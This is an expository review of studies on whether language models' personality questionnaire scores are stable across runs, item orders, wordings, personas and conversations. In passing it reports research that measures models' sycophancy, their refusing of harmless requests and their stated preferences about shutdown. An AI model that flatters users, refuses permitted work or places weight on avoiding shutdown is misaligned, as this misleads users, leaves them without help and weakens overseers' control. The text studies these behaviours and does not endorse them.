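| Term | Trait as a distribution | Model as a player of roles | Human questionnaires do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Part of the spread, but noise in the average | Noise | Noise |
| Wording | Noise | Noise | Evidence against the questionnaire |
| Context | Part of the trait | A new subject if it assigns a persona, otherwise a passing state | Possibly a trait in itself: adaptability |
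| Model | Difference between subjects | Difference between default personas, but noise for an assigned one | Unclear without a valid questionnaire |
| Version | Real change, or a new subject | Change in the default persona, but noise for an assigned one | Unclear without a valid questionnaire |

Researchers have to make the same decision about interactions. If one model is outgoing in chat and reserved at work, and another is the reverse, that pattern is part of their personalities on the first view. On the first two views, it is noise if two models swap places when a question says "lively" instead of "energetic".

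Repeating a question reduces only the variance between runs. Suppose the variance is 0.10 between models, 0.10 for the interaction of model and wording, and 0.30 between runs. A researcher who asks one wording 100 times gets a reliability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.003), or .49. Asking ten wordings ten times each also takes 100 answers, but gives a reliability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.003), or .88. The average effect of a wording does not matter here, because it shifts every model's score equally.

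Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found that differences between models can depend heavily on the prompt format. The study measured preferences, not personality. It asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, in five formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. In the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished the models came from the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4% would survive a change of format. Hung estimates that a reliability of .80 would take about 38 formats. Personality questionnaires may depend less on format, but testing this requires more than one format.

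*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler method for answers to survey questions. It calculates one standard deviation across ten random runs, another across 30 versions of the prompt, and a third across the models' averages. When a model refuses to answer, it treats the spread between runs as undefined, because a model that refused ten times in a row would otherwise seem perfectly stable.

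### Rank order needs a population

Rank-order stability can only be measured across a group of subjects, and studies of language models usually have very few independent ones. With six model families and an observed retest correlation of .80, the 95% interval runs from about −.03 to .98, so the result is compatible with anything from no stability to almost perfect stability.

The same correlation would have a lower limit of about .50 with 16 families, and an interval of about .67 to .88 with 49, the number in *Personality Without Persons?*. Counting all 244 models separately would make the interval too narrow, because models from one family are not independent. Families from different developers may not be fully independent either, since they may have been trained on much of the same text.

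Researchers could get a larger population by assigning 1,000 personas to one model and ranking the personas. This would measure how consistently the model keeps the personas apart, not how models differ. Researchers could also raise the reliability by choosing more extreme personas, even if the model were no more consistent. With an error variance of 0.25, personas whose true scores have a variance of 1 give a reliability of .80, while personas with a variance of 4 give .94.

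### Who does the rating?

Animals are rated by people, and some of the same raters can return for the second round of ratings. Most personality scores for models are self-reports, so when a new model version fills in a questionnaire, both the subject and the rater have changed. A lower neuroticism score could mean that the new version writes more calmly in conversations, or only that it describes itself differently.

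People, or another model, can separate these possibilities by rating conversations from both versions in random order without knowing which version produced each one. A rating model's standards will not drift while its weights and prompt stay the same, and it has no access to its earlier ratings unless someone supplies them. It can still be biased, for instance in favour of writing that resembles its own.

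Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, compared models' self-reports and observer models' scores with ratings by people who read the conversations. The observers' scores were closer to the human ratings on every trait. They also correlated better with the human ratings on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but self-reports correlated slightly better on conscientiousness and, for some models, better on extraversion.

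Self-reports also predict behaviour poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Big Five self-reports had average correlations of no more than about .07 with behaviour, even within the same conversation. Broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviour in people either, so part of this weakness comes from asking about broad traits. Questions about the particular behaviour had an average correlation of .40, but this was also within the same conversation, with the model's earlier answers still in the context.

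Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. A model's self-description could therefore stay the same for years and still predict poorly how it treats users.

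## Does a model give the same answers when it is asked again?

A researcher can repeat a questionnaire with a model in at least three ways. They can send an identical prompt and sample a new answer, reorder the items, or reword the items without changing their meaning. A model can give steady answers in one of these tests but not in another.

Sending the same prompt again shows how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, whatever the question. Perfect agreement at that setting is therefore not evidence of a trait. Changing the order of the items matters only if earlier questions and answers stay in the model's context, which they don't if every item starts a new conversation. Rewording an item changes the prompt, so it can change the answer even at a temperature of 0.

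Results also depend on whether researchers compare single answers, trait scores or the ranking of several models, because any of these can stay the same while another changes.

### Two tests, five days apart

Some early studies reported that ChatGPT's personality scores varied little between repeats, but they did not calculate a retest coefficient. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, and calculated intraclass correlations (ICCs). They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the other six in June 2024, and prompted the models to pretend to be human. The developers released no updates between the two tests.

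Because the weights stayed the same, waiting five days was no harder a test than waiting five minutes. The study mostly measured sampling noise, although its subtitle refers to "temporal stability".

The chimpanzee studies used ICCs to compare animals, but Bodroža and colleagues used them to compare the items of one scale, answered by one model. The ICC is high if the items that the model agreed with most on the first day are also the ones it agreed with most on the second. They accepted a scale if its averaged ICC was at least .50 and the 95% interval excluded zero. This standard is lenient, since an averaged ICC of .50 is equivalent to a single ICC of only .33. Llama 3 met it on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16 (15 by the published table), GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on six and Gemini on five. GPT-3 and Mixtral met it on fewer scales than GPT-3.5 but more than GPT-4.

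In this study, the ICC could be low even when the answers barely changed. GPT-4o's altruism scale had an ICC of about zero, yet its published mean and standard deviation imply scores of 4.75 on one day and 5.00 on the other. The scale has four items, so one answer differed by one point. The ICC was near zero because the model agreed strongly with every item, so there were almost no differences between items that could repeat from one test to the other.

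By contrast, GPT-4's conscientiousness score on one Big Five questionnaire was identical on both days (3.67), even though the ICC was zero and its answers to individual items agreed less than chance would predict. The trait score alone therefore didn't show that the answers had changed.

Bodroža and colleagues suggested that models with fewer parameters (another word for weights) might be steadier. A much larger study soon found the reverse.

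### The same questions in 250 orders

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models ranged from about a billion to 685 billion parameters. The set of tests, called PERSIST, used 71 items from two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

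In the main test, each model answered the items one at a time, in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the context. The temperature was 0, so the differences between runs came from the order of the items and not from sampling. For example, a model may be less likely to agree that it "is talkative" if it has just agreed that it "tends to be quiet" than if the talkative item comes first.

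Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is modest variation for a single item. A trait score that averages nine such items has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the items vary independently, but it will vary more if one early answer shifts many later ones in the same direction.

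The main result from Tosato and colleagues shows that one pass through a questionnaire is a poor measurement, because the order of the items affects a model's answers. Averaging over many orders would largely solve this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a model's average answers to an item in two separate sets of 125 random orders would typically differ by about 0.04 points. The result therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

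The advantage of larger models may also be smaller than it looks, as Tosato and colleagues suggest. The larger models' scores were closer to the ends of the scale, and a model that almost always answers 5 has little room to vary.

To test rewording, the researchers had another model write 100 versions of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, answers varied more with rewording than with reordering alone. The 19 smaller models showed no clear difference. Large models may therefore be less sensitive than small ones to the order of the items but still sensitive to their wording.

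Human questionnaires contain many items that hardly apply to a model, which might explain some of the instability. Bodroža and colleagues suspected that items about cleaning an office or travelling in bad weather contributed to it. Tosato and colleagues tested the idea by adapting questionnaire items to models, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before.

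Writing out reasoning before answering also failed to help. In most comparisons, across models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude families, answers varied more with reasoning than without it. These comparisons used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at 0, so the variation came from sampling as well as from item order. In many of the models, reasoning made the final rating more certain but less repeatable. For instance, a model might write in one run that it talks with a great many people and agree with an item about sociability with near certainty, then write in the next run that it has no social life and disagree just as firmly.

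### How wavering answers can give a correlation of .99

Other results from 2026 look far better. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Factor analysis reduced 240 such statements to 100, which measure five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, always in a new conversation.

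Contreras then compared the models' average scores from runs 1 to 15 with their averages from runs 16 to 30. The correlations ranged from .965 for deference to .994 for verbosity. Yet every model gave more than one answer to every item over its 30 runs.

Averaging accounts for part of this. Each score in the comparison is a mean over 15 runs and at least ten items, so most of the sampling noise has cancelled out. The Spearman–Brown formula, rearranged for 15 runs, estimates how well two single runs would agree:

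single-run correlation = r / (15 − 14 × r)

The estimated reliability of a single run is .92 for verbosity, so one run would rank the models almost as well as 15. For deference it is only .65. That estimate is rough because there were only 25 models, but it is clearly lower than a reader would expect from the 15-run reliability of .965.

The spread between models is the other part of the explanation. In the following invented example, four models take a questionnaire twice, and every model's score changes by 0.6 points. In one group the models' underlying scores are one point apart, and in the other they are half a point apart.

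| Model | One point apart: run 1 | One point apart: run 2 | Half a point apart: run 1 | Half a point apart: run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2.55 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.05 | 2.45 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.95 | 3.55 |
| D | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.05 | 3.45 |
| Correlation between runs | .89 | | .60 | |

If each model's scores vary by the same amount between tests, the correlation between tests can be much higher when the models are further apart. In Contreras's data, deference had the smallest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between models, and responsiveness had the largest, at 0.66. All 25 models scored below 2 for deference on the five-point scale, so even a little noise could change their order. A high correlation is good evidence that researchers can tell the models apart, but a user who wants to know whether one model will give the same answer tomorrow needs to know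 how much that model's answers vary.

The correlations also cover only one of the three ways of asking again. Every item had its own conversation, so order could not matter, and Contreras did not test reworded items. The models also responded to short scenarios about the same tendencies as the statements, choosing one of four responses each time. Their ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the statements, with an average correlation of −.07, so the question format mattered far more than the choice of run.

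The models' self-descriptions were repeatable, but they did not match behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the five traits, the models' self-ratings had an average correlation of .09 with the human ratings. For guardedness the correlation was −.14, even though people and three models acting as judges largely agreed on which models were guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but even that is uncertain because there were only 25 models.

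In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They report high single ICCs across items for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the steadiest, and Kimi-K2 had a lower ICC. As in the study by Bodroža and colleagues, these ICCs compare items within one model. The questionnaires included items on fairness and on sadistic impulses, and a model that always endorses the first kind and rejects the second will have a high ICC even if its answers to milder items vary.

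The procedure also removed some of the instability. If a model refused an item or gave an unusable reply, the researchers sent the item again, for up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that refused four times and then answered 3 was recorded as answering 3. After these attempts, 13% of items still had no answer, and the ICC included only items with valid answers in all five runs. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 38% of items had no answer, so its ICC covers only the questions it reliably answered.

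The pattern of missing answers was also fairly repeatable. Sha and colleagues trained standard classification programs to recognise which of the nine models had produced a set of responses. On a run they had not seen, the programs were right 81% to 83% of the time using the answers and 67% to 78% using only which answers were missing, compared with 11% for guessing. Programs trained on one language and tested on the other were right at most 78% of the time. Each model's responses clearly have some repeatable features, but these need not reflect personality.

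The researchers also changed the instructions slightly while keeping the items the same, and the effect varied by model and questionnaire. But they used one set of instructions in April 2026 and the other in June, so some of the difference could come from changes the companies made in between.

### Choosing between a gamble and a sure amount

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had models make choices rather than describe themselves in a questionnaire. Models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here an imaginary currency, not pieces of text) and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15. The researchers presented each amount 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which the model was indifferent, known as its certainty equivalent. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that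 prefers a sure 7 is risk-averse. A model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but prefers a sure 10 to the gamble gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

They then tested whether the result changed when they repeated or altered the prompt. The table gives the results in tokens for four recent models. Higher numbers mean less stability.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
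|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The first row gives standard deviations, and the other rows give the largest difference between versions of the prompt. For rewordings and added sentences, the researchers left out the most extreme fifth of the versions, so some versions may have had an effect even where the value is zero.

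Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every measure. The paper's text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models", but this must be a slip, because the same passage treats the other three models' near-zero figures as a sign of stability.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. Newer models were generally steadier, whether or not the prompt changed, although a few of the smaller models were exceptions. Within each generation, larger models were steadier than smaller ones. Choices also moved towards risk neutrality across generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

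The researchers think the two trends have the same cause. Newer models seem more likely to calculate the gamble's expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Early models made more risk-neutral choices when they saw all the amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. If this is right, the steadiness could come from repeating the same calculation and is not evidence of a lasting attitude to risk.

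It may also explain why reasoning had a different effect in PERSIST. Reasoning about the gamble leads to one answer because half of 20 is always 10. A model can't work out a single answer to "I see myself as someone who is talkative" in the same way, and more reasoning gives it more ways to reach different answers.

Rules other than expected value can also produce steady choices. Mikaelson and colleagues also used realistic stories in which models tended to be cautious. Rewording a story hardly changed the choices when a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. The choices shifted several times as much when the story gave only a lower number, such as less revenue, and left the model to judge how much that mattered. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the situation lets it settle on a single rule.

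A model that gave steady answers about one gamble could still have a different attitude to risk in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average value. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that discount rose from about 5% at $10 to about 15% at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious with a person's tokens than with its own (certainty equivalents of 7.98 for the person's and 9.10 for its own), while GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices for both. Taking more care with a large sum or somebody else's property can be reasonable, so these differences are not noise in the way that option-order effects are.

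### Errors that repeat

Averaging over many runs, orders and wordings removes errors that vary, but not errors that are the same every time. One such error is response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the question. A model that tends to choose "agree" for every statement will do so again a week later, so its scores will be highly repeatable despite the bias.

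Questionnaires can offset a habit of giving the same answer to every item by including reverse-keyed items, for which agreement means less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. On a scale of 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second, while a model that answers 4 to every item would answer 4 to both. The usual scoring subtracts the answer to a reverse item from 6, so the person scores 4 on both items and averages 4. The model scores 4 and 2 and averages 3, the middle of the scale. If the questionnaire had only forward items, the model would score 4 every time it was asked and look just as anxious as the person. With only reverse items, it would score 2 every time and look calm.

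Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to separate traits from bias in 56 models. On a five-point scale, before any reversal of the answers:

trait = 3 + (average answer to forward items − average answer to reverse items) / 2

bias = (average answer to forward items + average answer to reverse items) / 2 − 3

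The anxious person has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0, while the agreeable model has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

The same reasoning works for a whole group. If individuals differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward items will agree less with the reverse ones, so the correlation between the two averages will be negative, whereas differences mainly in bias will make it positive. Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in the models. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

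Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the share only to between 78% and 87%. Each model's bias was also stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general eagerness to please does not explain the bias.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. When all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, models' answers to different items had an average correlation of .61, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The correlation fell to about zero when forward and reverse items were balanced. Across the 29 measures, the higher the proportion of reverse items, the less consistent the models' answers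 were, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people.

The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models, so it would be high even for models with real traits if training had made those traits nearly identical. But most of the models also had trait scores near the middle of the scale, and a strong shared character would have produced scores further from it. The choice of models is a more serious limit, because 46 of the 56 were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models showed less bias than the others, though more than people do, but ten models are too few to draw a firm conclusion about the strongest systems.

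Bias may also explain some of the high correlations in Contreras's study. The scales for boldness and verbosity kept few reverse items, and they had the two highest correlations between runs, .992 and .994. However, the models also differed widely on these traits, which could explain the high correlations too. The same kind of bias can affect choices between gambles. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by almost a full token when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Repeating the questions in only one order would not have revealed this shift.

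Scoring the forward and reverse items separately at each test can help distinguish a change in a trait from a change in response bias. If a model becomes more neurotic, it should agree more that it worries and less that it keeps its cool. If it agrees more with both, its response bias has changed.

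## Does a model's personality hold across conversations and system prompts?

Most of the tests in the last section repeated a question or changed its order or wording. In everyday use, much more of the context changes. A chatbot may have been discussing chess for an hour before somebody asks what it values, and the company running it may have told it to play a cheerful shop assistant. A stable personality should persist through some of these changes, but not all.

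### Tolkien's characters after a chat about chess

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) adapted psychology's measures of rank-order and profile stability to compare two conversations instead of two points in time. They used a 40-item questionnaire that scores ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, rather than the Big Five traits.

The researchers told a model to play one of 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people. A second copy of the same model played a human user and opened with a fixed request about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After the copies had exchanged three messages, the researchers asked each questionnaire item separately, with the same chat before it. They repeated this for every persona and topic. These topics have little to do with values, so Gandalf should score as high on benevolence after a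 chat about chess as after one about a joke, and should rank above the villains both times.

Of the 21 models, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct kept the personas in the most consistent order. Its average correlation between topics was .43 for Tolkien's characters and .50 for real people. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored only .20 and .15 for Tolkien's characters. In studies of people, the equivalent figures were .57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and .66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. Kovač and colleagues note that the comparison favours the models, because a few messages about chess should change a personality far less than eight years of life.

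Some of the reshuffling may come from noise rather than the change of topic, since each value score is based on only about four items and sampling adds random variation. If scores within one chat had a reliability of .60, a correlation of .43 would mean a true stability of about .72. Giving each persona two separate chats on the same topic would show how much of the reshuffling is due to noise.

Profile stability was much higher. With no persona, Mixtral's ordering of the ten values correlated at .84 between topics. Its profiles were also fairly stable when it played Tolkien's characters, even as the chats grew longer, but rank-order stability fell from .42 after three messages to .15 after 43.

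If the personas were becoming alike, their profiles would still match from one chat to the next but their rank order would be mostly due to chance, which would explain both results. Kovač and colleagues checked and found that the personas did drift towards a similar profile, so profile stability was high partly because the model had stopped playing different personas.

The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, so the correlations are mainly of historical interest. Later studies with newer models and more detailed personas have produced very different results.

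### What it means when the persona explains 92% of the variance

For *Stable Personas*, researchers tested seven models in December 2025, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was an adult with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave it no persona. In each of 3,473 separate conversations, a model described a typical workday and then filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three observer models rated each account without seeing the persona description. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the accounts, and their average ratings agreed closely with the observer models' (ICC .95, with a 95% range of .57 to .99).

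Self-reports averaged 29.0 for the strong persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 1.2 for the weak one. The persona explained about 92% of the variance in these scores. About 7% remained unexplained after also accounting for the model and the format of the description.

The researchers treat the 7% as fluctuation between identical conversations, but some of it is systematic. Their statistical model has no interactions, so an effect that varies from persona to persona mostly ends up in that 7%. For example, the moderate persona came in three formats that were supposed to be equivalent. Self-reports averaged 21.1 when the persona "sometimes" had each problem, but 15.1 when its symptoms were rated 3 out of 7 and called mild. Differences between the formats account for about 40% of the variance in the moderate persona's scores. Variation between identical conversations must therefore be less than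 7%.

As with a model told to be outgoing, these scores mainly show that the models follow instructions. In the strong persona's description, the person often loses focus, forgets appointments and interrupts others, and the questionnaire asks about similar symptoms. A model could answer most items by looking them up in its prompt, and if every model did so perfectly, the persona would explain 100% of the variance. The same weights produced a score near 1 with one description and near 29 with another, so the score reflects the description rather than the model.

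A lasting trait of the model itself would be easier to see in the 344 conversations without a persona, where the average self-report ranged from 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 17.9 for Claude. Based on the published means and standard deviations, differences between models account for about 53% of the variance in these conversations, compared with 0.3% in the full data.

Even these differences may not reflect personality. Observers rated symptoms in the same conversations at an average of only 2.2, far below the models' self-reports. The seven models' rankings on the two measures were also unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −.07. GPT OSS, for example, had the second-highest self-report and the lowest observer rating. Four of the seven models had average self-reports between 16 and 18, close to the midpoint of the scale, as would be expected if they tended to choose middling answers.

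Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, found nearly the opposite split with a similar method. They gave six models descriptions of five real patients from published case studies. The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance in self-reported symptoms, and the choice of patient for only 14%. All five patients had an eating disorder, so the personas were much more alike than in the ADHD study. The models also exaggerated the resemblance. The patients' real scores ranged from 2.64 to 5.25 on a 0-to-6 scale, but the models' averages for them ranged only from 4.92 to 5.48 when they had the full case description.

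The simulated patients' scores varied very little across 50 runs. The standard deviation was typically 2% to 4% of the mean for five of the six models, and 7.7% for the sixth. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the answer was identical in all 50 runs. But the scores were wrong in the same direction each time. The mildest patient had a real score of 2.64, while the models' averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. The simulated patients described strong dissatisfaction with body shape and weight at every level of severity, so a trainee who practised on them would meet the same stereotype each time.

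### Drift within a conversation

The second experiment in *Stable Personas* used 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. A partner asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The model reported its symptoms after turns 6, 12 and 18, and the observers rated everything it had written up to that point.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
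|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Weak symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Self-reports stayed stable while the observers' rating of the strong persona fell by 3.5 points. The persona description was still in the context at turn 18, so the observers' ratings are a better measure of whether the model was still acting on it.

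The size of the fall depended on the model. The strong persona lost 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 4.8 with Llama 3.3. According to the paper's text, Claude was the most stable, with a loss of 1.6, but the table shows a smaller loss of 1.3 for Gemini.

The real fading may have been greater than 3.5 points. If the observers averaged over everything they had read, the early turns would have raised the later ratings. Turns 7 to 12 alone would then rate about 13.1, and turns 13 to 18 about 11.4, some six points below turns 1 to 6. On the other hand, the conversation may simply have moved to subjects that gave the persona fewer chances to show symptoms. The researchers also suggest that the observers may judge long texts differently from short ones. Agreement among the three observers fell as the text grew, from an ICC of .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18.

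Haase and colleagues' design avoids two of these problems. Their simulated patients answered nine questions in three blocks, about a Friday night with leftover pizza and cake, a corporate lunch, and the past week's eating. The blocks came in random order, so no topic always came last, and observers rated each block separately. This time the observers' ratings fell for GPT 5.4 and GPT OSS but rose for Gemini and DeepSeek.

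Self-reported symptom scores drifted upwards in four of the five models in this experiment, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. The shifts are statistically clear because each model had about 100 conversations, but they are no larger than ordinary variation between runs. Most of the rise came from questions about restricting food. The patients' scores were already too high, so the longer conversations made them less accurate.

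An average can also hide drift in opposite directions. Without a persona, self-reports in the ADHD study rose by only 0.4 points on average, but Gemini's rose by 3.2 between turns 6 and 18 while Llama's fell by 2.5. The observers' rating of Claude rose from 2.1 to 4.5. These figures are tentative because they come from about 20 conversations per model, but they suggest that a model's default persona may be less steady in conversation than the group average implies.

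A model can also fail to adopt its assigned persona in the first place. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based about 1,200 personas on respondents to an international survey of values. The personas debated subjects such as remote work and retirement age in a series of conversations, and carried a summary of each one into the next. More than half did not express their assigned values at the start, while only 2% to 7% drifted later. If researchers compare only the first and last conversations, a persona that the model never adopted will look stable.

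### Described places and life events

Other researchers keep the persona the same and change the situation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (*PTCBENCH*, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems (software that wraps a model in extra instructions, memory or tools). They then gave it again after describing one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events. Each trait has twelve items and a maximum score of 60, so a 12-point change is equivalent to moving one step on every item.

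GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 after it was given a description of a divorce. Claude Sonnet 4's scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points. The largest changes were in AutoGen, an agent system whose conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places.

AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini, which typically lost only about two points of conscientiousness when tested alone. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the software around them. AutoGen's answers in the described situations were also repeatable, with a single ICC of .91, among the highest in the study. Answers can therefore be very consistent within one setting and still change greatly between settings.

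The prompt may have caused much of this change. It told the models to immerse themselves fully in the situation, which "might subtly influence" their reactions. It also showed them their earlier scores and asked them to retake the test under the new conditions. A model could easily infer that the researchers expected different answers. To separate the effect of the event from the effect of the prompt's wording, the researchers would need to use the same prompt with an uneventful situation, such as an ordinary afternoon at home.

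Yu and colleagues also ran each assessment three times and repeated any set whose averaged ICC was not above .80, so the published scores leave out some of the instability. Their comparison with people is hard to use because the text reports changes of 12 to 14 points for Claude after a divorce, but the coefficient in the table is 0.071, close to the human value of 0.051.

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a much better design. The researchers wrote 100 personas with different genders, home continents and personalities. Each persona filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, read about one of 11 life events, wrote a short reflection and filled in the questionnaire again. As a null test, the researchers also had every persona on eight models take the questionnaire twice with no event, in separate conversations.

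The table gives the average size of the change, ignoring direction, in points on a five-point scale for four of the eight models. The last column subtracts each persona's retest change from its change after an event, so it can differ slightly from the result of subtracting the rounded averages.

| Model | Retest with no event | After event and reflection | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
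| Grok-4.3 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.051 | 0.157 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.025 | 0.228 | 0.202 |

GPT-5.5's scores changed by 0.100 points after an event, but they typically differ by 0.064 on a retest with no event, so subtracting the retest change leaves an excess of 0.036. Across all eight models, the retest change ranged from 0.025 to 0.080, and the excess was clearly above zero for each. Subtraction gives a cautious estimate. If real shifts and random errors are independent and follow bell curves, they partly cancel, and GPT-5.5's real shifts would average about 0.077 points.

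Wang and colleagues then checked whether the shifts depended on the exact wording. They rewrote each event and reflection prompt and compared the average change under the old and new wording for each of the 55 combinations of event and trait. The direction of change matched in 80% to 93% of the combinations, depending on the model.

The retest had no conversation before the second questionnaire, whereas the event condition included a message about the event and usually a written reflection. Some of the excess could therefore come from having any conversation at all. A chat of the same length about something trivial would be a stricter control.

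Even when a model's scores shift by more than noise, the shift may not match how people change. In the main study of 11 models, scores moved about as often on traits that a life event is not known to change in people as on traits that it is known to change. For 27 combinations of event and trait, research on people gives an expected direction of change. The models' typical response matched that direction in 14 and reversed it in 13. Retirement was the worst case. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but in every model most of the personas that changed became more conscientious.

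The events hardly changed the order of the personas. Their scores on a trait had a standard deviation of about 0.7 before the event, and the changes in score typically had a standard deviation of 0.19. If the spread was the same afterwards, the correlation between scores before and after the event was about .96, far above the .43 that Kovač and colleagues found after small talk. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues also described each persona's habits in detail, while the earlier models had to infer a character's values from little more than a name.

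To test whether the shifts last, the researchers asked three unrelated questions, about scheduling, weather and office supplies, and then repeated the questionnaire. Between 63% and 85% of the changes that had exceeded the retest noise were still in the same direction. But the event was still in the context, so this shows only that a few unrelated messages did not erase its effect.

Changes in the personas' self-descriptions were also weakly related to changes in their choices. The personas picked actions in ten short scenarios before and after each event, and changes in these choices correlated with changes in trait scores at between .003 and .105.

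### When should context change the answer?

Kovač and colleagues distinguish wanted effects of context, such as a model expressing different values when told to play Gandalf, from unwanted ones, such as its values changing because of a chat about chess. The right amount of change depends on the use. Researchers who simulate a varied population need a model that can play different people on request. For a public assistant, it may be safer if some values stay the same even when a user gives it a persona.

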